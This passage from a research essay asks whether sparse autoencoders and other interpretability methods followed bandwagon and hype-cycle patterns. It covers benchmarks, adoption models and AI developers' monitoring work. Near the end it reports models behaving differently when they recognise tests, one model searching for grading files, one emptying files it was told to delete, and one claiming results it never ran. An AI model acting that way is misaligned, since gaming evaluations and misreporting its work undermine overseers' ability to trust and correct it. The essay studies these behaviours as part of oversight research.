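SAEBench was meant to replace the misleading score with better ones, but these had problems too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) found that two of SAEBench's measures could fall as an SAE trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Both were among the five on which Matryoshka had won. He then compared four variants of the Matryoshka design, training each three times from different random starting points. Only seven of 34 measures reliably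 distinguished the variants, and four of those measured reconstruction. On several of the others, each random start produced a different winner. The benchmark was better at separating very different designs, but most incremental projects compare similar ones.

### Did the tools come first?

Fujimura's account predicts that newcomers arrive after the tools, and some of the evidence fits. Shu and colleagues list thirteen variants of the basic SAE, and the papers they cite on them all date from 2024 or later, after training code became public in October 2023. However, several of the best-known variants came from companies that didn't need public code, such as DeepMind, which wrote its own.

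Marks and Mueller likewise wrote that they were releasing their dictionaries because more people were beginning projects of this kind. That was two months after Anthropic's paper, when the tools were still crude. They added that they had trained the dictionaries because they wanted to work on an application and had none to use. So the first wave of researchers came for the results and built their own tools, which then made it easier for others to follow. Fujimura's mechanism can't explain that first wave, though it may explain the second.

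The number of available features is a poor measure of how many people use them. Neuronpedia grew from 600,000 features in March 2024 to over 60 million a year later, but a single release, Gemma Scope, had more than 30 million.

Gemma Scope offers a slightly cleaner test, because it came three months after Anthropic had shown that SAEs worked on a large commercial model. Gemma Scope seems to have affected what people studied. Karvonen and colleagues ran their main comparisons on layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, one of the places where Gemma Scope offered the widest choice of dictionaries. Chanin used the same layer in May 2026, although much newer models were available. The dictionaries are only part of the reason, because the model is also small, takes little compute to run, and makes results comparable.

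In March 2025, after the peak, DeepMind's team stepped back from fundamental SAE research, Lin made Neuronpedia's code public, and SAEBench appeared as a paper. In the null explanation's terms, researchers' estimate of the method's value was falling, but so was the effort needed to use it. If effort affected adoption, some people should have kept using SAEs, and they did. DeepMind itself released Gemma Scope 2 later in 2025, covering the whole Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). By October 2026 Neuronpedia was hosting SAEs for that year's Gemma and Qwen models. But Chanin alone had contributed five of the site's collections, so a long list of releases doesn't necessarily mean a large community.

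### Why people said they joined

Public statements give little support to the prediction that newcomers would talk about speed and careers. Nanda wrote in his replication that he was excited about the potential of SAEs and wanted to see how well they would scale. Smith and colleagues recalled hoping that, with a little extra work, SAEs would make models "super interpretable and easy to play with". The SAELens page comes closest to Fujimura's picture. One of its aims was to "Make Research like Play", on the grounds that good tools make research exciting and enjoyable. Enjoying a method is a reason to choose it whether or not it solves the main problem.

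Career motives may still have mattered. Fujimura's interviewees talked about grants and jobs, but people are less likely to mention them in a post announcing their work. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) advertised jobs in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their answers, and described the field as small but growing quickly.

In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso attributes much of the spread of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Nanda's personal influence. Other records confirm at least that Nanda mentored extensively. Bloom was working under him at MATS when Neuronpedia turned to SAEs. Nanda and Marks supervised SAEBench, which was also a MATS project, and Nanda wrote the list of open problems in the Gemma Scope paper. The records don't show how many of his students would have studied something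 else if he had preferred it.

Researchers can be enthusiastic about a method without having used it successfully. Garriga-Alonso thinks that finding a model's concepts is the only way to understand it fully, and that SAEs are the best attempt so far, although they "did not help me at all" in his own research.

### Funders and late joiners

The prediction about funders fails. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund, paid for a year of work on Neuronpedia, and the foundation Open Philanthropy supported SAEBench. Neither seems to have presented SAEs as the return on an earlier programme under attack, the way the National Cancer Institute's director had presented oncogenes. DeepMind, which had spent heavily on SAEs, did nearly the opposite when its team publicly questioned the investment seven months after releasing Gemma Scope.

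Neuronpedia's developers were similarly frank in their launch post, where they asked "what if SAEs suck?" and answered that the site would then help people find out quickly. Neuronpedia's change of direction is the nearest parallel to the oncogene story, because it let Lin reuse a platform for explaining neurons. In that respect he resembles the tumour virologists, who found a new use for their expertise, more than the officials who funded it.

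There is one clear example of someone treating the popularity of SAEs as evidence. In a forum post, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, a self-described outsider asked how seriously to take some bad results. (The title alludes to a brain scan that seemed to show activity in a dead salmon.) The poster guessed that half of mechanistic interpretability was about SAEs and thought it unlikely that so many talented people had gone astray. The fourth prediction requires this reasoning, but the poster was forming an opinion, not choosing a research project. Researchers who took up SAEs late had both better tools and more company than those who started early, so it is hard to tell which influenced them. The same problem weakened Fujimura's evidence.

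### Why CCS stayed small

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) had a paper and code but nothing like Neuronpedia or Gemma Scope, and it never attracted as large a following as sparse autoencoders. If the package theory is right, the missing tools would explain the difference.

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) hardly needed such tools. It fits a single simple formula to a model's activity, so anyone who could run the model could easily try it. If ease of use were enough to start a bandwagon, CCS should have had one before SAEs did.

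CCS left researchers few further questions to study. It looks for one direction, and the obvious next step is to check whether that direction tracks truth. An SAE produces thousands or millions of features, which researchers can interpret, compare between layers and trace as they interact, and they can start again on a new model. The Gemma Scope paper lists 25 open problems, from detecting jailbreaks to working out how a model adds numbers. Fujimura's idea of a doable problem helps explain this difference, but the problems came more from the method itself than from its software.

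An even simpler explanation is that people built fewer tools for CCS because it failed sooner. Researchers could check CCS against labelled answers, and Farquhar and colleagues had undermined it within a year. At the same age, SAEs had several libraries, a public browser and 2,000 free dictionaries, and no single result had refuted them. With only two methods to compare, the lack of tools could as easily be a result of CCS's short life as a cause of it.

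### Where the comparison with oncogenes breaks down

A package of theory and tools matters most when it lets groups with little in common work together. Oncogene research had to win over virologists, drug companies and members of Congress. SAEs had a much smaller audience whose researchers already had a great deal in common, and many of the same people made the tools, used them and judged the results. Bloom created SAELens, helped to run Neuronpedia and co-wrote SAEBench. Chanin worked on SAELens and SAEBench and later published an audit of SAEBench. Some outsiders had an interest in SAEs, such as Goodfire, a start-up that built a product on them, but nobody needed to win over legislators.

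The tools also became less standardised than the biologists' tools. If two laboratories sequence the same piece of DNA and get different letters, one of them has made a mistake. Researchers had no equivalent check for a dictionary of features. In an early 2024 update on its *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's team said that it kept finding interpretable features without clear evidence that they were the "true" ones. That August, Lieberum and colleagues wrote that there was no consensus on how to measure an SAE's quality. By the following spring, Smith and colleagues doubted whether a model has a set of true concepts to find.

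Tests on networks with random weights did not settle whether SAEs detect something a model has learned. In a reply under Neuronpedia's launch post, one of its developers cited an Anthropic test in which an SAE found noticeably different features in a random network than in a trained one. Many of the random network's features responded to just one word or symbol. This suggested that SAEs were detecting something the trained model had learned. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reported that the usual automatic scores did not distinguish the two kinds of network. Garriga-Alonso blames the scoring method more than the SAEs, but it is hard to show whether he is right without a correct dictionary to compare against.

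## Does the Gartner hype cycle describe how technologies really develop?

Fujimura's model explains how researchers come to adopt a method, but it explains little about what happens when the method disappoints them. Gartner's hype cycle covers that stage. On its curve, expectations for a new technology rise too high, fall, and then recover as people learn what it is good for. Most technologies don't follow this curve. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is losing hype* (2024) estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence.

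### Five phases and two curves

Jackie Fenn, a Gartner analyst, introduced the curve in 1995. Marketoonist's *metaverse hype cycle* (2022) quotes her later description of it as "really an observation". She had noticed that enthusiasm gave way to disillusionment when a technology proved harder than people thought, and that mass adoption followed once somebody, "often Apple", got it right. Linden and Fenn (2003), in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*, set out the phases in detail:

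1. *Technology trigger.* A breakthrough, a demonstration or a press release attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist.
2. *Peak of inflated expectations.* The press discusses how the technology will change business and society, and start-ups multiply. Hardly anyone has adopted it, and early products are awkward and expensive. In 2002 a Bluetooth headset cost $200, although Linden and Fenn expected the chip inside to end up costing about $5.
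3. *Trough of disillusionment.* Early trials fail in public, journalists lose interest, and suppliers merge or close. The survivors go on improving their products.
4. *Slope of enlightenment.* Companies learn where the technology helps and where it doesn't. At the start of this phase, often far fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted it.
5. *Plateau of productivity.* Mainstream adoption takes off, typically once about 30% of the intended users have the technology.

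Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, identify two theories underneath this shape. One concerns expectations, which shoot up and collapse. The other is the S-curve of performance, which improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as the technology nears its limits. Gartner offers no formula for combining them, but an invented one shows how the sum behaves:

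$$E(t)=10\,e^{-(t-2)^2/2}+\frac{P}{1+e^{-(t-8)}}.$$

The first term is the spike of expectations, which reaches 10 in year 2. The second is performance, which is halfway to its final level $P$ in year 8. If $P$ is 6, the total is 10 in year 2, 0.4 in year 5 and 5.9 in year 12, which is the shape of the hype cycle. If the technology never works, $P$ is zero. The peak is then the same, and the total is 1.35 instead of 1.46 in year 4 and zero by year 12. The first four years therefore give almost no evidence about whether a recovery is coming. The recovery comes entirely from the second term, so anyone who draws the full curve has assumed that $P$ is above zero.

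The trough also depends on timing. If performance reaches its halfway point in year 2 instead of year 8, the total falls from about 13 to about 6 and stays there, with hardly any dip.

### How Gartner places a technology

Gartner's analysts decide by consensus where a technology belongs. According to Linden and Fenn, they rely mostly on the level of hype for the early phases and on evidence of maturity for the later ones. The Irish Times' *Charting innovations' path along the 'Hype Cycle'* lists stock market activity, media mentions and client enquiries among the inputs.

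The vertical axis has no unit, and Gartner has not always labelled it the same way. It was "visibility" on the 2003 chart, but the explanation accompanying Gartner's *Hype Cycle for Trends Beyond Technology, 2024* (2024) says the axis measures expectations. A scandal can raise visibility and lower expectations. Linden and Fenn write that hype typically disappears once a technology is fully mature and has millions of users, because only a few specialist magazines still cover it. So the line tracks attention as it rises and falls, then something closer to use. A plot of attention alone could rise, fall and stay low even for a technology that succeeded completely.

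Gartner's analysts place each technology on a curve that is already drawn, so the chart can't show a technology with a differently shaped history. Linden and Fenn do describe such histories. They write that instant messaging and text messaging skipped the peak and the trough, yet they class both as "fast-track" technologies that pass through the cycle in two to four years. "Phoenix" technologies, including artificial intelligence, go through the cycle repeatedly. "Ghosts" work but find too few buyers, and other technologies become extinct before the plateau. These categories fairly describe how varied technologies are, but a model that includes all of them fits any history.

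The timetable is just as loose. Linden and Fenn give five to eight years for a normal technology and one or two decades for a slow one. Gartner now says three to five years is common. Mark Raskino, who wrote a book on the hype cycle with Fenn, told The Irish Times that cycles last from 10 to 30 years.

Technologies also vanish from the charts. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed Gartner's old lists for *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016). The first list, from 1995, included object-oriented programming, which has since become ubiquitous; speech recognition, which took decades longer to mature than expected; and "emergent computing", which has dropped out of public consciousness. Christian Dahlen, in *The Fog of Technology*, puts the typical period of close tracking at 1.5 years, shorter than the fastest cycle in Linden and Fenn's scheme.

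These disappearances make the curve look more reliable than it is. Suppose a chart lists 50 technologies. Ten years later 40 have failed and dropped off, eight are in wide use and two are still struggling. Someone who looks only at the ten survivors will conclude that 80% of technologies succeed, when the true figure is 16%.

### How many complete the cycle?

Steinert and Leifer examined Gartner's charts for energy and utilities from 2003 to 2009, which covered 46 technologies. They compared the charts with counts of news articles and internet searches for three of these technologies: tidal power, solar photovoltaics and power stations that turn coal into gas before burning it. They concluded that they "must strongly criticize" Gartner's approach and urged the company to base it on an explicit mathematical model. Their study is better evidence about Gartner's procedure than about technologies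 in general, because seven years is too short to watch a slow energy technology go from trigger to plateau, and counts of news articles and searches measure attention without showing whether people's confidence rose or fell.

Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies in its reports. They kept the idea of hype but suggested that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within existing models of a technology's life, without assuming that all three will occur in order. Steinert worked on both studies, so they aren't fully independent.

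Some data do fit the curve. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact*, a 2014 paper on hype-type curves, observed that earlier research had rarely confirmed the hype cycle experimentally. It then presented publication data on organic light-emitting diodes, a display technology, that matched its model of such curves at least qualitatively. This was one example out of many tests, so it shows that such curves occur but not how often.

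Journalists at The Economist extended Mullany's work, using Gartner's placements over the years and some calculations of their own. They found that about a fifth of technologies complete the cycle, and estimated that six in ten of those that enter the trough never rise again. Technologies that complete the cycle must be among the four in ten that do rise again, so the two figures imply that at least half of all the technologies entered the trough.

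The technologies in the article's examples followed different paths. Railways and the internet went through a boom, a crash and a recovery. Cloud computing and social media grew without a general bust, and solar power seems to be doing the same. Carbon nanotubes and home 3D printers went from euphoria to disappointment and had not meaningfully recovered.

The estimate of six in ten may be too high. A technology that fell recently may still recover, and one that vanished from the charts may have survived under a different name. Linden and Fenn give the example of machine learning and statistical regression, which merged in the 1990s and re-emerged as data mining. The count also depends on the analysts' judgements about which phase each technology was in. Even so, the error would have to be large for recovery to be the normal outcome.

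Other figures are weaker. Dahlen reports that 18% of tracked technologies reach adoption and, in *The Peak of Inflated Expectations is not the finish line* (2025), that 31% of those at the peak reach it, after seven years or more. He doesn't explain how he counted. His 18% covers every route to adoption, whereas The Economist found that about a fifth of technologies reached adoption through the full hype cycle and many more by other routes, so the two counts must use different definitions or data.

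*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) is more favourable. It cites a study of 151 technologies, Kaivo-Oja, Lauraéus and Knudsen's *Picking the ICT technology winners* (2020), as demonstrating that most pass through all five stages. But the study's abstract describes a ranking of the technologies on Gartner's charts from 2008 to 2017, with augmented reality first and quantum computing third. A ranking of chart positions doesn't show how many technologies went through all five stages, and a ten-year window would miss much of any slow technology's development.

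### Promises that come due

Linden and Fenn attribute the curve to human nature, arguing that people react to different technologies in the same way. That doesn't explain why cloud computing didn't follow the cycle. Sociologists who study expectations offer a more specific mechanism. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) note that many ventures need investment long before they have anything useful to show, so they rely on the promise of future results to keep the money coming until then.

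Harro van Lente, who co-wrote *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), has described how such promises turn into requirements. A laboratory might tell a funder that its new battery material will double the range of electric cars within five years. The funder pays and writes the target into the grant, and rival laboratories now need a plan of their own in case the claim is true. If the range has grown by only 30% after five years, the laboratory has failed, even though its battery is better than that of a laboratory that succeeded by promising and delivering 10%.

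On this account, disappointment should arrive when promised results are due, and its depth should depend on both what people promised and how the technology performs. A technology whose developers promised little could rise without a crash, and one that did crash would not necessarily recover.

The mechanism also links the two curves that the hype cycle adds together. The Economist recounts that Britain's railway companies used capital raised during the mania to build the network after the crash. Telecoms firms had laid the internet's fibre-optic cables by the time the dotcom bubble burst. In such cases, money raised on inflated expectations funded the later performance. Disappointment can instead cut off money that a technology still needs. *Semantic Web and Software Agents* (2025) notes that the literature has only sketched how the two curves interact.

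Gartner's chart can itself influence how technologies develop. Van Lente's *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* describes technical developments as full of formal and informal expectations, and a published forecast is one of them. Steinert and Leifer found that the hype cycle strongly influences large companies' investment decisions. A technology may therefore lose investment because Gartner placed it in the trough.

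This doesn't show that every technology goes through boom and bust. Nik Brown, writing about biotechnology, describes researchers as buffeted between hype and disappointment, but concedes that this might be exaggerated.

### Who believes the promises?

How far expectations fall also depends on whose expectations they are. Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance systems of nuclear missiles, argued that people one step removed from a piece of research trust it most. The engineers who tested the missiles knew how many assumptions lay behind each accuracy figure. Officials committed to the programme saw only the figures and had few doubts. Outsiders and supporters of rival weapons were more sceptical. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the research, the line dips in the middle, at what MacKenzie called the *certainty trough*. This is a low point in doubt, so it means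 nearly the opposite of Gartner's trough.

MacKenzie studied a single, unusual technology that could be tested decisively only in a nuclear war. But if his pattern holds more widely, the hype cycle could misrepresent what researchers think. Share prices, press coverage and client enquiries reflect the views of investors, journalists and buyers, many of whom are about as far from the research as MacKenzie's officials were. Their confidence could collapse while the researchers' confidence barely changed, because the researchers had known about the problems from the start. The awed cell biologists in Fujimura's study also fit MacKenzie's middle group. A fair test would measure researchers' confidence separately from the confidence of people who fund or use their work.

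### A guide for buyers

Gartner defends the curve as a way to help companies time their purchases. It says a company shouldn't buy a technology because everyone is talking about it, or dismiss one because they have stopped. Linden and Fenn advise even adventurous companies to adopt a technology before the trough only when it matters to their strategy. They recommend other tools, such as scorecards, for ranking technologies against each other. In its current explanation, Gartner also acknowledges that some innovations "fall off along the way".

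This advice holds up fairly well, even if most technologies in the trough stay there. Suppose a company spends $10,000 to reassess a technology that would save it $100,000 if it recovered. With a 40% chance of recovery, the reassessment is worth $40,000 on average. The company can also wait for others to develop the technology and buy the finished product. Someone deciding whether to keep developing it can't wait like that, and needs to know how likely it is to recover.

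Gartner's analysts have sometimes promised more than advice on timing. *A model for picking technology winners?*, a review of Fenn and Raskino's book, reports that the book claimed to give managers a proven way to anticipate the future of innovation in their industry. Because this is a claim about the future, it needs to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

The rise and fall can't test the hype cycle, because researchers acting independently (the null explanation) would produce the same peak, and so would promises that come due. The hype cycle also predicts a recovery. To test that prediction, someone would have to choose a measure and a deadline in advance, keep the same measure throughout, and find out what became of the technologies that left Gartner's list. The measure should be use, because attention can stay low after a technology succeeds. A new technology that has inherited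 an old name shouldn't count as a recovery. On The Economist's figures, predicting a recovery for every technology in the trough would be right four times in ten, so always predicting failure would be more accurate.

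## Do alignment methods follow the hype-cycle curve?

Gartner's analysts place technologies on the hype cycle by judgement, whereas *Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a formula to place AI research topics on it. The study covered 13,388 papers from 35 months of Hugging Face Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for notable new preprints, up to April 2026. A language model labelled each paper with about three topics.

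For every topic with at least 15 papers, they calculated its share of all the labels in each month. They then divided its current share, averaged over the last three months, by its share in its best single month. Call this ratio δ. A topic that peaked at 4% and now stands at 2% has a δ of 0.5. They also fitted a straight line to the last six months to see whether the share was growing. Their rules, slightly simplified, are:

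1. *Trigger*: the topic has been active for eight months or less, or it is small and more than 60% of its papers are from the last eight months.
2. *Peak*: δ is above 0.7 and the best month was one of the last six, or δ is above 0.65 and the share is rising strongly.
3. *Trough*: δ is below 0.65 with no clear growth, or below 0.75 with a steep decline.
4. *Slope*: δ is below 0.65, but the share is growing again.
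5. *Plateau*: none of the above applies.

By these rules, reinforcement learning was at its peak in 2026, and large language models were in the trough. Mechanistic interpretability, which includes sparse autoencoders (SAEs), had reached the plateau. Du and colleagues also found that the median topic took eight months to reach its highest share and then lost half of that share within one month.

The rules don't support concluding from this that interpretability has followed the hype cycle and recovered from its disappointment, although it looks that way at first.

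### What the phases measure

A topic is on the plateau when it fits no other rule, which in practice means its share is at least 65% of its best month's share and isn't changing much. The label isn't evidence of a recovery, because a topic can get it without ever having been in the trough.

The trough is just as misleading. Large language models are placed there because their share of the labels fell, although Du and colleagues note that the number of papers was still growing. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers accepted at five leading AI conferences. The number with a language-model keyword rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025, which would be unusual if researchers were disillusioned with the topic.

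The same conference data also conflict with the placement of mechanistic interpretability. Khanbayov and Kurban counted 13 papers on it in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025, and expect 300 to 500 a year by 2027. The conferences grew too, but the topic's share of papers still rose almost fivefold. So the topic has levelled off in one study and is about to boom in the other. The sources differ, since conference papers come out months after the work and Hugging Face voters have their own tastes, but the phase assigned to a topic clearly depends a great deal on who is counting and how.

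In *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classified topics from more than 100,000 conference papers as emerging, booming, mature or declining, based on recent growth and average publication year. Safety and robustness grew fastest. Unlike Gartner's phases, this scheme has no trough or recovery, so it describes the same literature without assuming that either will happen.

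None of these studies follows a single alignment method closely. Mechanistic interpretability includes much work that doesn't use SAEs, so the number of papers in the field could stay level even if SAE research collapsed and something else replaced it. Preprints and conference papers also leave out some announcements made elsewhere. Google DeepMind's team, for example, used a forum post in March 2025 to say it was stepping back from SAE research.

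### A collapse made of chance

Du and colleagues used monthly data, so the one-month collapse is the shortest they could have recorded. Many topics are also small enough for chance to produce a collapse that fast.

Take a topic that attracts three papers a month on average for 20 months, with no trend. If the papers arrive independently, the probability of getting exactly $k$ in a given month is $e^{-3}3^k/k!$. Some months bring one paper and others five. The best of the 20 months typically brings six or seven. The month after that is an ordinary month, and the chance that it brings three papers or fewer is

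$$e^{-3}\left(1+3+\frac{9}{2}+\frac{27}{6}\right)=13e^{-3}\approx 0.65.$$

Three papers is half of six and less than half of seven, so the topic has about a 65% chance of losing at least half its papers in the month after its peak, even though nothing about it has changed. Across many such topics, the median time to fall by half would be one month.

Chance can also explain the slow rise. If a topic has no trend, its peak is about equally likely to fall in any of the 20 months, so the median topic would take around nine months to peak. Du and colleagues found eight months. We would therefore expect the pattern they describe, that topics "peak slowly but fade fast", even if topics had no trend.

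The same problem affects the phases, because δ compares a three-month average with a single month that was high by chance. For the steady topic, δ would be roughly 3 divided by 6.5, or 0.46, which would place the topic in the trough of disillusionment unless its last few months happened to show growth.

Monthly counts are much less noisy for large topics. If a topic averages 100 papers a month, chance will rarely move the count by more than about 20, so a fall by half would be a real decline. Some topics also faded slowly, such as instruction tuning (training a model on examples of instructions and good responses), which took seven months to fall by half. Du and colleagues could separate real collapses from lucky months by averaging the peak over three months too, and by checking how often the same collapse appears when they shuffle each topic's months at random.

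### Rising and falling like an epidemic

Even a real rise and fall wouldn't single out the hype cycle. In the 1960s William Goffman and Vaun Newill suggested that a scientific idea spreads like an infection. In the simplest version, researchers are either susceptible (they haven't taken up the idea), adopters, or "recovered" (they have dropped it). With $S$ susceptible researchers and $I$ adopters in a field of $N$ people, the number of adopters changes at the rate

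$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{S}{N}I-\gamma I.$$

Here $\beta$ is how many people an adopter would win over each month if everyone were still susceptible, and $\gamma$ is the fraction of adopters who lose interest each month. Suppose the field has 400 people, with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$. The number of adopters grows until only a fifth of the field, 80 people, is still susceptible. It peaks there at about 190, then falls towards zero.

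This curve has the shape of a boom and bust without anyone having been disappointed. People lose interest at the same rate throughout, and the fall begins when there are too few newcomers to replace them.

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, applied models of this kind to Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists use to organise long calculations about particles. Their versions also let new people join the field and others leave. If a fraction $\mu$ of the field leaves each month and as many people arrive, adoption settles at

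$$I^*=\left(\frac{\mu}{\gamma+\mu}-\frac{\mu}{\beta}\right)N.$$

In the example, if eight people leave and eight arrive each month, $\mu$ is 0.02 and the number of adopters eventually settles at about 50. The number starts at two, peaks at around 180 after a year and a half, falls to just over 40 in the fifth year, and then slowly rises to its lasting level. So an epidemic can also end in a plateau, and even a small recovery, without the method getting any better. A recovery would favour the hype cycle over an epidemic only if it were larger than this and resulted from better performance or from people learning what the method is good for.

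Use of Feynman diagrams never collapsed in the data. Bettencourt and colleagues tracked the first six years in the United States and Japan and the first eight in the Soviet Union, and adoption was still growing at the end. They plotted the cumulative number of authors, which can't fall, so the continued growth is weaker evidence than it looks. But their best fits also implied that physicists gave up the diagrams very slowly, over a time comparable to a career. Apparently a useful calculating tool can spread without going through a trough, even when some object to it. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau told a student that it would be "immoral" to chase such fashions.

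Bettencourt and colleagues had to search the journals page by page, because some authors cited the founding papers without using the diagrams and others used the diagrams without citing the papers. Keyword counts like those in *Paper Espresso* would not have separated attention from use. Bettencourt and colleagues also modelled rival ideas, and found that someone who takes up a rival is then unlikely to adopt the original, much as a vaccinated person is unlikely to catch a disease. An alignment method can therefore fade because new students take up a competitor, whatever the method's own results.

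### Have sparse autoencoders recovered?

SAEs are the best place to look for a recovery, because DeepMind's retreat in March 2025 gives a clear low point. The team went further in December 2025, announcing in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it no longer aimed to completely reverse-engineer a neural network. It would instead choose concrete safety problems, measure progress on practical "proxy tasks", and try the simplest methods first.

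Its main example came from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become good at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's internal activity that represented being evaluated. When they subtracted it as the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. This technique, called steering, needs only some contrasting examples to find the direction. SAEs did no better at the task, despite all the work that had gone into them. Nanda (2025) used the same case in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* to argue for judging interpretability by objective tasks.

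The DeepMind team, which had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, was critical of its own work. It thought it had learned little in the first six months after Anthropic's founding paper about whether SAEs could make any activity interpretable. It had expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. Results on making models forget selected knowledge were similarly poor.

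But the team also said that SAEs had helped researchers find things they weren't looking for, such as a model's internal record of which people and places it knows about, and a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. The team's rule of thumb was that SAEs are useful when you don't know what to look for, but that when you do, it is better to collect labelled examples and use something simpler.

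This is close to Linden and Fenn's slope of enlightenment, but confidence didn't recover much. The team was still interested in using SAEs to expose a scheming model, but it repeated that SAEs weren't useful enough to justify the field's investment in them. It also thought researchers could more easily make a large difference by studying reasoning models.

The strongest evidence of renewed use comes from Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used it to watch for bad behaviour during training. An automated process picked out the features that matched concepts such as deception, cheating on a task and distress. Anthropic then regularly sampled records of the model's training and flagged any in which one of these features was more active than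 in 99% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged records into groups and discarded the harmless ones, such as those where the model was only reading about deception. Staff read the most worrying groups.

The system found real problems. In one record, a feature for "strategic manipulation" became active while the model was searching the computer for files that would show how its work would be graded, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files, but a bug left it without the tool to do so, and it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt and shame was active as it considered doing this. Anthropic sometimes fixed the training problems the system uncovered. Anthropic had never before applied the technique on this scale.

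That is a substantial practical use, and a more demanding one than "Golden Gate Claude". But DeepMind's team was the one that had stepped back, so heavier use at Anthropic doesn't show that any team lost confidence in SAEs and then regained it. It also doesn't show that SAEs worked better than the alternatives. Anthropic chose most of the concepts in advance, so by DeepMind's rule of thumb, linear probes might have worked as well.

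The same report shows where SAEs helped less. To measure whether the model internally represented a situation as a possible test, Anthropic used a direction found from contrasting prompts and a newer tool that describes internal activity in words. When Anthropic tried to explain how training had made some bad behaviour more common, it struggled to connect the changes to particular features. In some cases, searching the training data for key phrases worked better.

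### From features to sentences

The newer tool belongs to a family of methods that may be replacing SAEs. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (May 2026) describes how they work. Researchers make three copies of a language model. The first is the one they want to study. The second describes a piece of the first copy's internal activity in ordinary language, and the third tries to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. Training rewards the second and third copies when the reconstruction is close, on the theory that an accurate description should contain enough information to rebuild the activity.

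Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) both reconstruct a model's activity from a more readable form, but an SAE uses a list of features that someone has to interpret, while an NLA produces a sentence. For example, when a model is writing a couplet, the sentence may show that the model already plans to end the line with "rabbit".

Anthropic gave NLAs the sort of practical test that many SAE papers had lacked. It trained a version of Claude to have a hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and had an automated auditor try to work out the motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor succeeded 12–15% of the time with NLAs and less than 3% of the time without them, even with other interpretability tools. Most attempts still failed, and a planted motive may be easier to find than a natural one.

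NLAs have faults similar to those of SAEs. Their descriptions can be wrong, and one included a white jacket that the text never mentioned. A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, just as a good reconstruction score didn't guarantee that SAE features were meaningful. NLAs also take a lot of compute, because they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation they examine.

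By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 described its analysis of the model's internals in terms of NLAs. A Claude-based investigator used them to review records that other monitoring had already flagged. In one record, the model wrote that a new strategy for a computer game won decisively "in my runs". It had no way to run the game, and the NLA described the passage as invented. The analysis did not mention SAEs, but Anthropic may still have been using them elsewhere. It had used them in April for large-scale monitoring during training, and in May it said that NLAs were too expensive for that purpose.

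So the evidence suggests a successor to SAEs more than a recovery. SAEs still have some specialised uses, but the goal of reading what a model is thinking has moved to NLAs and similar methods. Some of the people and tools moved too. Adam Karvonen was first author of both SAEBench and a 2025 paper on "activation oracles", a related way of turning activity into text. Neuronpedia, which grew by hosting SAE features, now hosts a demonstration of NLAs. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists DeepMind's new approach as a separate agenda.

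If methods for reading a model's internal activity were plotted together as a single line, the line might show a boom, a trough and a recovery, but the recovery would reflect the success of a method other than SAEs.

SAEs may still recover. Linden and Fenn's fastest technologies take two to four years to complete the cycle, so even at that pace SAEs, which date from September 2023, could take until September 2027. A convincing recovery would require SAEs to improve and laboratories to then return to them for tasks where they had preferred other methods.

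Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which dates from December 2022, has already reached that four-year limit. Anthropic did not include it among the recurring methods it listed for studying Mythos Preview's internals. Anthropic did use pairs of contrasting prompts, as CCS does, but it knew which prompt in each pair expressed the concept, and CCS was meant to work without that knowledge.

### RLHF lost papers but kept its job

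In mid-2024, about 25% of the reinforcement learning papers in Du and colleagues' data had reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a keyword. RLHF then gave way to two newer terms, group relative policy optimization (GRPO) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). By early 2025, GRPO alone appeared in about 65% of these papers.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces RLHF's reward model with an automatic check of, for example, whether a maths answer is correct or a program passes its tests. It works well when a computer can recognise a right answer, but it is much less help in deciding whether a reply to a grieving user is kind.

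GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, is a way of turning rewards into training. The model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward $r_i$. Its score is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)},$$

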